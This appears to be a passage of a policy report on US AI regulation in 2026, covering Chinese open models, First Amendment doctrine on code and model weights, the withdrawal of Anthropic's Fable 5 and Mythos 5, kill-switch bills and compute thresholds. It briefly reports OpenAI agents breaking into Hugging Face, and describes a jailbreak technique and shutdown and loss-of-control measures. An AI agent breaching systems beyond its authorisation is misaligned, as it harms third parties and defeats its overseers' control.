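The most influential argument for openness in Washington is now about China. It builds on Krikorian's point that Washington has little power over Chinese developers. If Congress makes it harder to publish American models, users may download Chinese ones instead, which would leave the danger in place and reduce American influence. Representative Ro Khanna, the top Democrat on the House China committee, told Rogin and Frankel, in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*, that the country has to lead on open source instead of relying on Anthropic's and OpenAI's closed models.

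Demand for the Chinese models is large. OpenRouter, an American service that passes developers' requests to many competing models, reports that DeepSeek received 31.8% of requests in the week beginning 2 November 2026, against 19.3% for OpenAI and 5.8% for Anthropic. Adding Z.ai, Qwen and Tencent brings the Chinese share to at least 47%. In the week to 22 November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), the six Chinese models in the top nine processed 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, while the three American models processed 19 trillion. A year earlier, the whole platform handled about 7 trillion tokens in a week, and only one Chinese model was in the top nine.

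These numbers come from an unusual group of customers, who have chosen a service that makes switching easy. OpenRouter's data does not cover ChatGPT use or purchases made directly from a developer, and it does not measure spending. It also leaves out downloaded models that people run privately, so it could understate the use of open models. Chinese models also had a large share of Hugging Face downloads, at 41% over the year before March 2026. Together, the figures show that developers who shop around often pick Chinese models, but they do not measure anyone's share of the world market.

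They also don't show that regulation helped China. Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads during 2025, when no American law restricted the release of weights. Price is a better explanation. An OpenRouter employee said the Chinese open models were 60% to 90% cheaper, and the leading American companies had chosen to keep their best models closed. Quality is also no longer much of an obstacle. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, came within three points of the best closed American model on a widely used index of benchmarks. The argument is therefore stronger as a warning about future restrictions than as an explanation of how China got ahead.

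The House committees proposed a national programme for American open-weight models in response to China. According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, the government would offer public computing power, shared evaluation facilities and lawful access to American frontier models for training. Uren, who supports the idea, expects OpenAI and Anthropic to hate the access provision.

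The same report proposes restricting open models made in China. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* lists proposals to prohibit them in federal systems and contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. An advocate who believes people should be free to run any model without permission can welcome the programme, but would have to oppose at least some of the bans. Some companies may act before Congress decides. Cursor has told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk.

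## Free speech and prior restraint as objections to AI safety law

If Congress restricted open models, Chinese or American, somebody would challenge the law under the First Amendment. Opponents of AI regulation often summarize the challenge as "code is speech". The slogan combines at least four claims, which a court could accept or reject separately: that computer code is speech, that a model's weights are speech, that the text a model produces is speech, and that a law requiring safety reports forces developers to speak.

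Judges in such cases have to decide whether the First Amendment covers the activity. If it doesn't, the government needs only a rational reason for its rule and nearly always wins. If it does, a law that targets the content of speech faces strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means. A law that burdens speech as a side effect of regulating something else faces intermediate scrutiny, which many laws survive because it requires only an important interest and a reasonably close fit between the law and that interest. Courts strongly presume that prior restraint, in which officials stop speech before publication or require a licence for it, is unconstitutional.

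### Computer code

In the 1990s, publishing strong encryption software online required an export licence from the US government. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician backed by EFF, sued for the right to publish his program without one. On 6 May 1999, in Bernstein v. Department of Justice, two of the three judges on a Ninth Circuit panel sided with him. They found that cryptographers use source code, the text programmers write and read, to state ideas precisely and check one another's work, and held that the licence requirement was therefore a prior restraint on speech. The dissenting judge called encryption source code "a building tool". The majority gave no opinion on object code, the version a computer runs.

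The panel's opinion in *Bernstein* lasted less than five months. The government petitioned for a rehearing in June (Department of Justice, *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision*, 1999). On 30 September the full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, in an order by Chief Judge Hug (1999). The rehearing later became moot and never took place. People still cite *Bernstein* as the case that made code speech, but the appellate opinion they quote is not binding precedent.

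Junger v. Daley is a stronger precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption source code on his website to show how computers work. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, much as musicians use a score that most people cannot read. But the court also held that the government could regulate what code does, subject to intermediate scrutiny, and it sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the encryption rules were valid.

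A year later, the Second Circuit showed how limited that protection might be. In Universal City Studios v. Corley, the defendant had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The court accepted that both source and object code can be speech when one programmer is communicating with another. It still upheld the ban on posting the program, because the law targeted the program's ability to make a computer decrypt a disc, which the court did not consider speech.

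The newest appellate ruling, issued by the Third Circuit on 12 February 2026, goes further. It concerned a New Jersey law against distributing computer files that can program a 3D printer to make a gun. The judges held that anyone claiming protection for code must show that the particular use of it communicates ideas, and that purely functional code gets no protection. They rejected the comparison with music because a score cannot make a non-expressive act happen just by existing. They also observed that nobody has a constitutional right to rob a bank, even as a way to teach bank robbery.

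The test the judges adopted depends on what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom and why, and what the code conveys. They did not decide whether gun files pass, because Defense Distributed, the company that publishes the files, had not explained in its complaint what they contained or expressed. The company had also turned down a chance to amend the complaint.

Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation (2026), a gun-rights group, have asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. They ask whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more" or only with further signs of expressiveness, and they argue that the appeals courts now disagree. On 25 September, Edwards (2026) reported in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* that the Court had told New Jersey to respond. This does not mean the Court will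 hear the case, but a decision would probably matter more to AI developers than anything in Bernstein.

### Model weights

No appellate court appears to have decided whether model weights are speech. Weights are a harder case than source code because nobody reads them and no person chose the individual numbers. They look more like object code, but even object code usually starts as text that somebody wrote.

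A developer can argue that publishing weights is speech, since the court in Corley treated object code as speech between programmers, and researchers share weights so that others can study how a model works. Under the Third Circuit's test, a university lab that publishes weights alongside a paper might well show that it is communicating with other scientists, but a criminal who runs the same file to break into a hospital network is communicating nothing. Release makes the file available to both, so a court reviewing a restriction on release would have to decide which use counts.

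The government's best analogy may be the aeronautical chart. Courts have treated charts as technical products, closer to a compass than to a book, even though they contain a lot of information. The Third Circuit relied on those cases to explain why code differs from pure speech. Model weights are arguably even less like a book than charts are, because they are hard for a person to read.

Özden, a Cornell law student, makes a more ambitious argument for protection in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, an essay on Anthropic's suit against the Pentagon. He relies on 303 Creative v. Elenis, in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites that conflicted with her beliefs. Anthropic writes a long document about the values it wants its Claude models to have, and trains them on it. Özden argues that the writing and the training are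 both expressive and that the finished weights embody the result, so the government cannot force the company to train Claude to have different values.

He warns that Congress could require every model to support the current administration without some such protection. His theory directly addresses this serious worry, but it offers less protection to a company that wants to release a dangerous model. A model's skill at finding security flaws in software is hardly a value that its developer set out to express, and a rule about that skill need not affect the company's values.

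### Model outputs

An AI model's outputs at least look like speech, and the free-speech group FIRE argues that developers make expressive choices when they select training data, fine-tune a model, write its standing instructions and filter its answers. FIRE made that argument in Garcia v. Character Technologies, a Florida mother's suit against a chatbot company over her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025 the federal trial judge, Anne Conway, declined to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds, a ruling that does not bind other courts. She was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, although she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech.

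It is hard to identify a speaker behind a model's outputs, because the developer shapes the model's general manner but seldom knows what it will write next. A company that claims the words as its own may also be liable if they are defamatory. Relying on users' right to read the outputs avoids the need to identify a speaker, because a reader can have an interest in a text whoever or whatever produced it. FIRE fears that if outputs fell outside the First Amendment, officials could decide what people may learn from chatbots. The users' right seems the better defence against that too.

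It still would not protect everything a model does. An agent that breaks into a server is carrying out an attack, even though it does so by generating text. The Third Circuit made a similar point about people, observing that laws against distributing ransomware are not automatically unconstitutional.

The theory a court adopts also matters. EFF and other groups supported Anthropic against the Pentagon with an argument based on Claude's outputs. Özden objects that under this theory the government could perhaps make the company retrain Claude and hand over the weights, then run the model itself. The words would no longer be Anthropic's, so its right not to speak them would not protect it.

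### Compulsory safety reports

Freedom of speech includes a right not to speak, so courts normally apply strict scrutiny when a law dictates a message. The main exception comes from Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel, a 1985 Supreme Court case on lawyers' advertising. Under that exception, the state may make a business disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells, if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Most consumer warnings are justified on similar grounds.

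The strongest precedent against compulsory safety reports is X Corp. v. Bonta. California had required large social media companies to report to its attorney general on how, if at all, they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and what they did about them. In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that these provisions were probably unconstitutional. The judges concluded that the reports were not commercial speech and that the law made companies take positions on political controversies. They applied strict scrutiny and found that California could have sought transparency by narrower means.

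A developer could make much the same argument against SB 53. Whether AI might cause a catastrophe is controversial, yet the law requires even a company that finds the idea far-fetched to publish a framework for dealing with it. In opposing California's new law on chatbots for minors, FIRE has argued more generally that disclosure mandates may force developers to say things they otherwise would not.

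The comparison has a weak point, though, because X Corp. was about a company's opinions of other people's lawful speech, while a safety framework describes how a manufacturer tests its own product and protects it from theft. That is closer to what courts allow under Zauderer. SB 53 also leaves the developer to write the framework. Özden classes the law as a content-neutral rule that needs only a rational basis. That looks too confident after X Corp., particularly since the Ninth Circuit would hear the appeal over SB 53, a California law.

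### An approval rule and a publication rule compared

Suppose Congress is considering two rules for models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Under an approval rule, a developer may not release such a model until a federal agency has tested and approved it. Under a publication rule, the developer may release the model at any time but must publish a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risk.

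A laboratory that challenges the approval rule so it can publish its weights must first persuade the court that releasing weights communicates something. Otherwise, the government wins easily. The laboratory will then argue that the rule is a prior restraint, because an official decides in advance what it may publish. The government will cite Corley and respond that it is regulating what the model can do when someone runs it, regardless of any ideas the weights may contain. A judge who accepts that argument will probably apply intermediate scrutiny.

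Even then, the law would have to limit the agency's discretion. In Thomas v. Chicago Park District, a 2002 case about permits for events in a park, the Supreme Court held that a content-neutral licensing scheme must have adequate standards and allow effective court review. If officials judge content, Freedman v. Maryland, an older case on film censorship, also requires strict time limits and requires the censor to justify the ban in court. An agency with power to block any model it considers unsafe would be vulnerable under both cases. An agency that had to apply published tests for hacking and weapons capability within 30 days, subject to appeal, would have a fair chance of surviving a challenge.

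A laboratory that offers only a hosted model publishes no code, so it would have to base a free-speech objection on the model's outputs or its users' right to receive them.

The publication rule causes little delay, so prior restraint is mostly not an issue. But the rule directly regulates speech, so the First Amendment applies whether or not model weights count as speech. If Congress required a developer to list the tests it ran and their results, the government could rely on *Zauderer* to defend the requirement. A demand for the company's views on whether AI threatens humanity would look much more like the reports in *X Corp.*

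So the rule that costs a developer less could face the stricter test. This is odd as policy, but under the doctrine the level of scrutiny depends on how a law affects expression, not on what compliance costs. The publication rule still looks safer, because Congress can remove its main weakness by asking developers for facts.

### The withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed something close to an approval rule on one company, without a statute written for the purpose. Early that month the president signed an executive order asking developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review. About two weeks later, Amazon's chief executive reportedly warned the Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak in Anthropic's Fable 5 (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, another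 new model, but Dario Amodei refused.

On 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to two of its models (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

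The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. David Sacks, quoted in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its product ahead of safety. The letter itself gave a different reason. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might obtain the models.

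The legal basis for Commerce's order was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in a few named countries, then applied its order to foreigners everywhere. It also questions whether using Fable is an export. Under the department's rules, showing source code or controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can be an export, but showing object code is not. Someone who types a question into Fable sees neither its source code nor its weights. Commerce might have replied that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities through distillation. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology firm with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June and argued, among other things, that Fable and its outputs were "informational materials" that the government may not restrict.

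The government lifted the controls before a court could rule on these questions. White House officials had at first demanded a guarantee that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts doubted any company could give. On 26 June Commerce let roughly 100 vetted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it rescinded the controls entirely. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

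EFF criticized the controls in an essay of 18 June, while they were still in force. It argued that Mythos was at most a modest improvement on existing models, that rival models with similar hacking ability faced only voluntary review, and that defenders had lost a tool for finding flaws before attackers did. It suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic again for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic spying. It also blamed Anthropic for feeding public anxiety about its own products.

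The complaint about unequal treatment is the essay's strongest part, and the government did little to rebut it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the measure or was legally required to (S&P Global, 2026). OpenAI's July breach of Hugging Face later weakened EFF's suggestion that fears about hacking were mostly hype, but it supported EFF's point that Anthropic's models were not uniquely dangerous.

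The constitutional argument, under the heading "Decades Later, Code Is Still Speech", is weaker. EFF relied on its victories over the encryption controls without mentioning that the Ninth Circuit had withdrawn its opinion. The facts also differ, because Bernstein wanted to publish his source code, whereas Anthropic kept Fable's weights secret and sold access to the running model. An argument from users' right to receive information would fit Anthropic's situation better, and EFF hints at one when it says that free expression requires access to such tools.

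EFF accepted that the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI "may ultimately justify limited regulations", and asked for rules that are rational, evenhanded and no more burdensome than necessary.

### Statutes against improvised orders

Safety advocates reply that EFF's argument is a case for legislation. Anthropic complied with the order but repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned that replacing clear standards with ad hoc orders could also let dangerous technology through. The Transformer opinion piece *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, whose author supports AI oversight, called export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had.

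A statute can specify in advance what a company must prove, require officials to give reasons, and set a deadline after which a court can intervene. Anthropic had none of these protections on the evening of 12 June. Rasser (2026) adds in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government lacks proportionate remedies, so it turns to emergency controls or private pressure. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objected to the order's secrecy and suddenness in terms that many safety advocates would accept.

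Private pressure may be the harder problem. In late June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to vetted customers because the White House asked it to, so neither OpenAI nor its customers had a formal order to challenge. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* argues that unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules, it may have only one-off private directives, which leave the public uninformed about the threat.

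The reply answers EFF's complaint about arbitrariness better than its complaint about speech. If model weights are speech, even a clear and evenhanded licensing law would have to satisfy the courts on prior restraint. A new statute would also not by itself stop a future Commerce Secretary from sending another letter under the old export powers. To prevent that, Congress would have to make its process the only one the government may use to take a model off the market, and the president would have to sign a bill giving up a power he has just used.

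## The charge that AI safety requires surveillance and central control

A law that gives developers a fair hearing can still worry civil-liberties groups, because an agency that controls AI models has to find out who is training and running them. Critics fear that this search would have no natural stopping point. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Sooner or later, an AI model will let one person or a small group cause a catastrophe.
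2. As computing gets cheaper, many people will be able to train such a model or run a copy of one.
3. The threat of punishment won't deter all of them, so a government has to stop them beforehand.
4. Nobody can tell from the outside what a computer is doing, so stopping them means watching everyone who has enough computing power.
5. Whoever does the watching, and decides who may run what, holds a power that is dangerous in itself.

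Safety advocates believe that models could cause a catastrophe and that paying damages afterwards is not enough. They disagree with the critics about how many people will be able to cause one and how much surveillance is needed to prevent it.

### Bostrom's hypothesis and Howard's warning

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work helped to found the field of AI safety, gave the best-known version of the first four steps in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been good or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if physicists had discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, some metal and a battery. Out of billions of people, a few would have done it whatever the penalty.

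Nick Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, countries cannot reliably solve problems that need global cooperation, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom considers four ways to prevent the devastation: restricting technology, changing people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. As an example of such policing, he describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officers to suspicious behaviour.

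Bostrom does not recommend building the panopticon. He leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He treats protection from "black balls", technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them, as one consideration in favour of surveillance, to be weighed against others. He also warns that the same system could shield a despot from revolt or let an intolerant majority control everyone's life. Critics who present the panopticon as the safety movement's programme are therefore wrong about Bostrom, though they are right that anyone who expects a black ball that is easy to make has a reason to want something like it.

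Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that proposals for standards, registration and possibly licensing for frontier developers would concentrate power. Like Andrew Ng, he thinks models are too general for anyone to guarantee their safety, so rules meant to make the models themselves safe end up restricting who may have them. He argues that a few companies and governments would then have full access, while everyone else would get a limited version or nothing. This imbalance would be worse the more powerful AI turns out to be, and it might be impossible to undo. Howard would rather regulate how people use models and keep access wide enough for society to defend itself.

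This is a good answer to anyone who counts only the risks of misuse. But wide access protects people only where defence can keep up with attack. A hospital can use a model to find and patch its own security flaws, but access to the same model does little to protect patients from a new virus before a vaccine exists. Avoiding regulation also doesn't keep power dispersed, since a few companies already hold the strongest models. Howard's warning is most useful for judging particular proposals, which differ a lot in how much they let the government see and control.

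### Identity checks for cloud customers

Few organisations own enough chips to train a frontier model, and many rent them from cloud companies. A know-your-customer rule requires cloud companies to identify their customers. One proposed by the US Commerce Department in January 2024 would have required American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep their names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses until two years after an account was closed or last used. If a foreign customer trained a large model that might help with malicious hacking, the provider would also have had to report the training run to Commerce, including its estimated compute and expected dates.

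Unlike the narrow reporting duty, the identity checks applied to every foreign customer, including someone renting a small server for a blog. Providers would also have had to question American customers enough to confirm that they were not foreign. Commerce could have restricted or banned accounts linked to malicious activity, but providers would have done the routine checks, so a customer who failed one would first have had to dispute it with a private company. The checks would have placed a serious burden on a dissident renting a server under a false name, with little benefit to AI safety.

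Egan and Heim (2023) proposed a version aimed more directly at AI in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Their scheme would apply only above a compute threshold chosen to capture high-risk frontier development. A cloud company already counts chip-hours for billing, so it can notice a very large customer without reading anyone's code or data.

The US government's current interest in rented computing comes mostly from its rivalry with China. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that on 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through overseas data centres. Any such rule depends on data centres knowing who their customers are. A revised bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban remote access from China to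 the most advanced chips.

### Chips that report their location

Chip location verification is meant to catch smuggling. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require export-controlled AI chips to have a way of verifying their location before they go abroad, and exporters to tell the Commerce Department if they learned a chip had moved or that someone had tampered with it. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 lawmakers were trying to attach parts of the bill to the annual defence act. Nvidia had meanwhile said it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips were.

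One method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers after a time *t* is at most this far away:

d = c × t / 2

where c is about 300,000 kilometres per second. If a server in Singapore gets an answer in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometres and cannot be in China. A slow answer proves nothing, because the network may just be busy.

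The server can determine roughly where one chip is but nothing about what it is computing. This is good evidence that designers can make verification reveal very little. The bill also affects owners of exported chips, not domestic buyers, although a manufacturer might find it cheaper to put the feature in every chip it sells.

The weak point is that controls could be added later. A chip that regularly proves its location could, with different software, shut down when the proof fails, and the manufacturer or a government could then switch off computers it does not own. Owners would also have little recourse, because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging an agency in court. A foreign data centre that the Commerce Department wrongly suspects of smuggling would mostly have to persuade the department that it was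 mistaken.

### Shutdown powers

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to stop a model. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to restrict, slow, suspend or shut down their systems, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026).

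Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill would subject very few companies to monitoring. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), a covered system must have cost more than $100 million to train at American cloud prices, and an operator that offers it to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. DHS would write the rules within 90 days of enactment. Companies would report covered incidents within 15 days, and DHS could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials. A company that defied an emergency order would face fines of up to $20 million a day.

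Broadband Breakfast's account describes no special appeal. An operator could presumably sue under the general law on agency decisions, but few would keep a model running at $20 million a day while waiting for a ruling. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, also contains emergency powers.

The tests that protect small developers also leave gaps. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others, so it might not have applied to the breach that prompted it. If the revenue test applies to each model separately, the bill would also exclude a new model in its first year, when people know least about it.

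Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to use such a power in time to stop a real intrusion, and far more likely to misuse it. The July breach supports his doubt about speed, since OpenAI took days to learn that its own agents were responsible. The withdrawal of Fable 5 makes his concern about misuse plausible. It also shows that officials will improvise a shutdown power if Congress does not define one. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that lawmakers have not made clear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off or when that would be justified.

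### California's kill switch and the reactions to it

In September, California Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave a state agency until 16 November to assess several possible changes to state law. One would require a kill switch for frontier models, with an independent organisation checking regularly that it works. Others would place such organisations inside the laboratories and make companies report loss-of-control incidents. The order asked for advice and did not itself impose a kill switch. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) pointed out that some of the proposals came from the bill Newsom had vetoed in 2024.

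The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which has campaigned since the 1980s for users' control over their software, objected to who would control the switch. Its campaigns manager, Greg Farough, did not oppose an off switch in itself, but in a post quoted in FOSS Force's *The FSF's Warning on AI Kill Switches* (2026), he called the proposal a dangerous precedent for "centralization of power over our computing", especially by the companies that supply the models. He would not trust even a well-meaning independent organisation to verify the switch, and he asked the agency to put the individual user's freedom first. FOSS Force took him to mean that only the user should be able to activate the switch.

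On that reading, the switch would be useless against a user who is carrying out an attack. Farough's objection is much stronger for models that run on a user's own computer than for hosted ones. The developer of a hosted model can already turn it off, so a kill-switch law gives the state a say over a power the developer already has. No one has that power over a model on a user's own computer, so a law would have to create it by putting remote control into the user's machine.

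EFF was more welcoming. In *EFF Statement on California Governor's Executive Order on AI*, Alajaji, Noble and colleagues (2026) called the order an opportunity for a needed conversation and said California could lead it, but they stopped short of endorsing a kill switch. They added that the most immediate problems were harms already happening, such as biased automated decisions in employment, rather than "sci-fi scenarios" about rogue superintelligence.

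The recommendations Newsom released on 18 November address some civil-liberties objections. The state could order a shutdown only on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. It would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, lift the order once the danger had passed, and investigate afterwards. A developer could challenge the order in court and ask for a temporary injunction, but would have to obey in the meantime. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an Arabic-language report, adds that the state would step in only if the company could not or would not act itself. Legislators would still have to pass the recommendations into law.

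Farough's distrust of verifiers also has some support within the auditing field. Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, told a state senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reported that the panel wants California to license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. That would make auditors less dependent on the laboratories but more dependent on the state, which is unlikely to satisfy the FSF.

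The plan would do little about a model that has already spread. As Al Bayan notes, the plan acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable. If legislators required a working off switch before release, they would in effect ban publishing frontier weights.

### Review by the National Security Agency

Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, access to covered models before first release and again after substantial modifications. Developers would also have to provide information about the models' training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or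 radiological weapons. The Commerce Department would write the detailed rules with the Defense Department, the NSA and others.

The review would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This protects developers, because officials could not block a model just by doing nothing, but it doesn't help a developer who thinks a recommendation is wrong. For that, the bill would need to let developers appeal to a judge who can see the evidence, some of it probably classified.

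Gottheimer chose the government on the grounds that outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances. The NSA has both, but it is also a spying agency that collected Americans' phone records in bulk until 2015, and it looks for security flaws partly to exploit them. The bill would give it access to every covered model's hacking ability before most defenders get it, which is close to the unequal access that Howard feared. The review does not require anyone to watch the public, but it could strengthen an agency that might do so. EFF had already told Congress in June that governments should not adopt powerful AI without strong safeguards for constitutional rights, according to *EFF Testifies to Congress on Protecting Americans’ Rights from Government AI* (Richman, 2026).

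A legislature could reduce the danger by having a civilian body such as CAISI do the review, with NSA staff advising on classified matters, and by barring the reviewers from using a submitted model for any other purpose.

### Whether high thresholds stay high

Safety advocates mainly reply that thresholds leave ordinary people out, and current figures support this. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so a single one would take about 8,000 years to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Renting enough of them to do it faster would cost about $140 million at $2 per chip per hour, in the same range as the $100 million test in H.R. 9917.

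The harder problem is that a given capability gets cheaper. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If that continued, and chip prices stayed the same, a capability that costs $100 million to train today would cost:

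| Time from now | Halving every 14 months | Every 8 months | Every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $55 million | $35 million | $19 million |
| 3 years | $17 million | $4.4 million | $0.7 million |
| 5 years | $5.1 million | $0.55 million | $0.02 million |

These estimates vary widely, and they are extrapolated from general language performance, so skill at designing a pathogen may not follow the same curve. But even in the slowest column, today's frontier comes within reach of a medium-sized company in five years, and cheaper chips, distillation and fine-tuning a free model would all shorten that time.

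So the threshold stays far above ordinary users, but the dangerous capability eventually falls below it. Legislators can then leave the threshold alone and let the capability spread without oversight, or lower it and monitor more people. According to the critics' argument, they will lower it after a disaster.

A threshold can also come to cover more or less without a vote. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed dollar threshold such as the one in H.R. 9917 permits larger training runs, while a fixed FLOP threshold covers smaller developers. Inflation has widened a banking rule in much the same way that cheaper computing widens a FLOP threshold. In the 1970s the US Treasury required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. It then left the figure unchanged for half a century, so the rule came to cover sums that would originally have been worth less than $2,000.

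Defenders of thresholds can answer that they never meant to monitor a capability forever. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that the largest developers will usually discover a dangerous ability first, which gives society time to prepare before it becomes cheap. The amount of time is uncertain, but CAISI's estimate that Chinese models trailed American ones by about eight months suggests months rather than years. That may be long enough to patch important software, but it is too short to develop and distribute a vaccine. A government could instead require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. This would mean monitoring the buyers of one material rather than everyone with a computer.

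The surveillance argument is strongest where an ability costs little to use, defence is slow and there is no such material to control. Running a downloaded model takes far less computing than training one, so none of the four proposals would help in such cases, and effective prevention would require inspecting private machines. Safety advocates conclude that action should come before release. None of the measures described here requires such inspection, but a digital-rights group has good reason to want a legal limit on their expansion. SB 53 includes a modest limit. A state department reviews the definitions each year and recommends changes, but only the Legislature can make them.

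## Disagreement inside open-source and digital-rights groups

The Free Software Foundation and EFF have both spent decades defending people's control over their own computers, yet they reacted differently to California's proposed kill switch. Such disagreements are common among open-source developers and digital-rights groups, and it is hard to predict someone's view on one AI question from their view on another. For example, a person who fears catastrophe may still want most models published, and a group that thinks this fear is overblown may want strict rules for AI companies.

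### Is catastrophic risk real?

Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton for their work on neural networks. In June 2023 they took opposite sides in a public debate in Toronto on whether AI research poses an existential threat. Bengio, who says ChatGPT changed his mind, argued that it does. He later supported SB 1047, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI without goals of its own.

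LeCun opposed SB 1047 and signed Mozilla's 2023 statement on openness. While he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he said that "the future has to be open source", as quoted in Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*. He has since left Meta to start a company based on his view that language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence.

If LeCun is right about language models, there is good reason to doubt that one will soon outwit humanity. His view is a weaker reason to dismiss catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, because a system can do a lot of damage without matching people at everything. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 despite whatever limitations they had.

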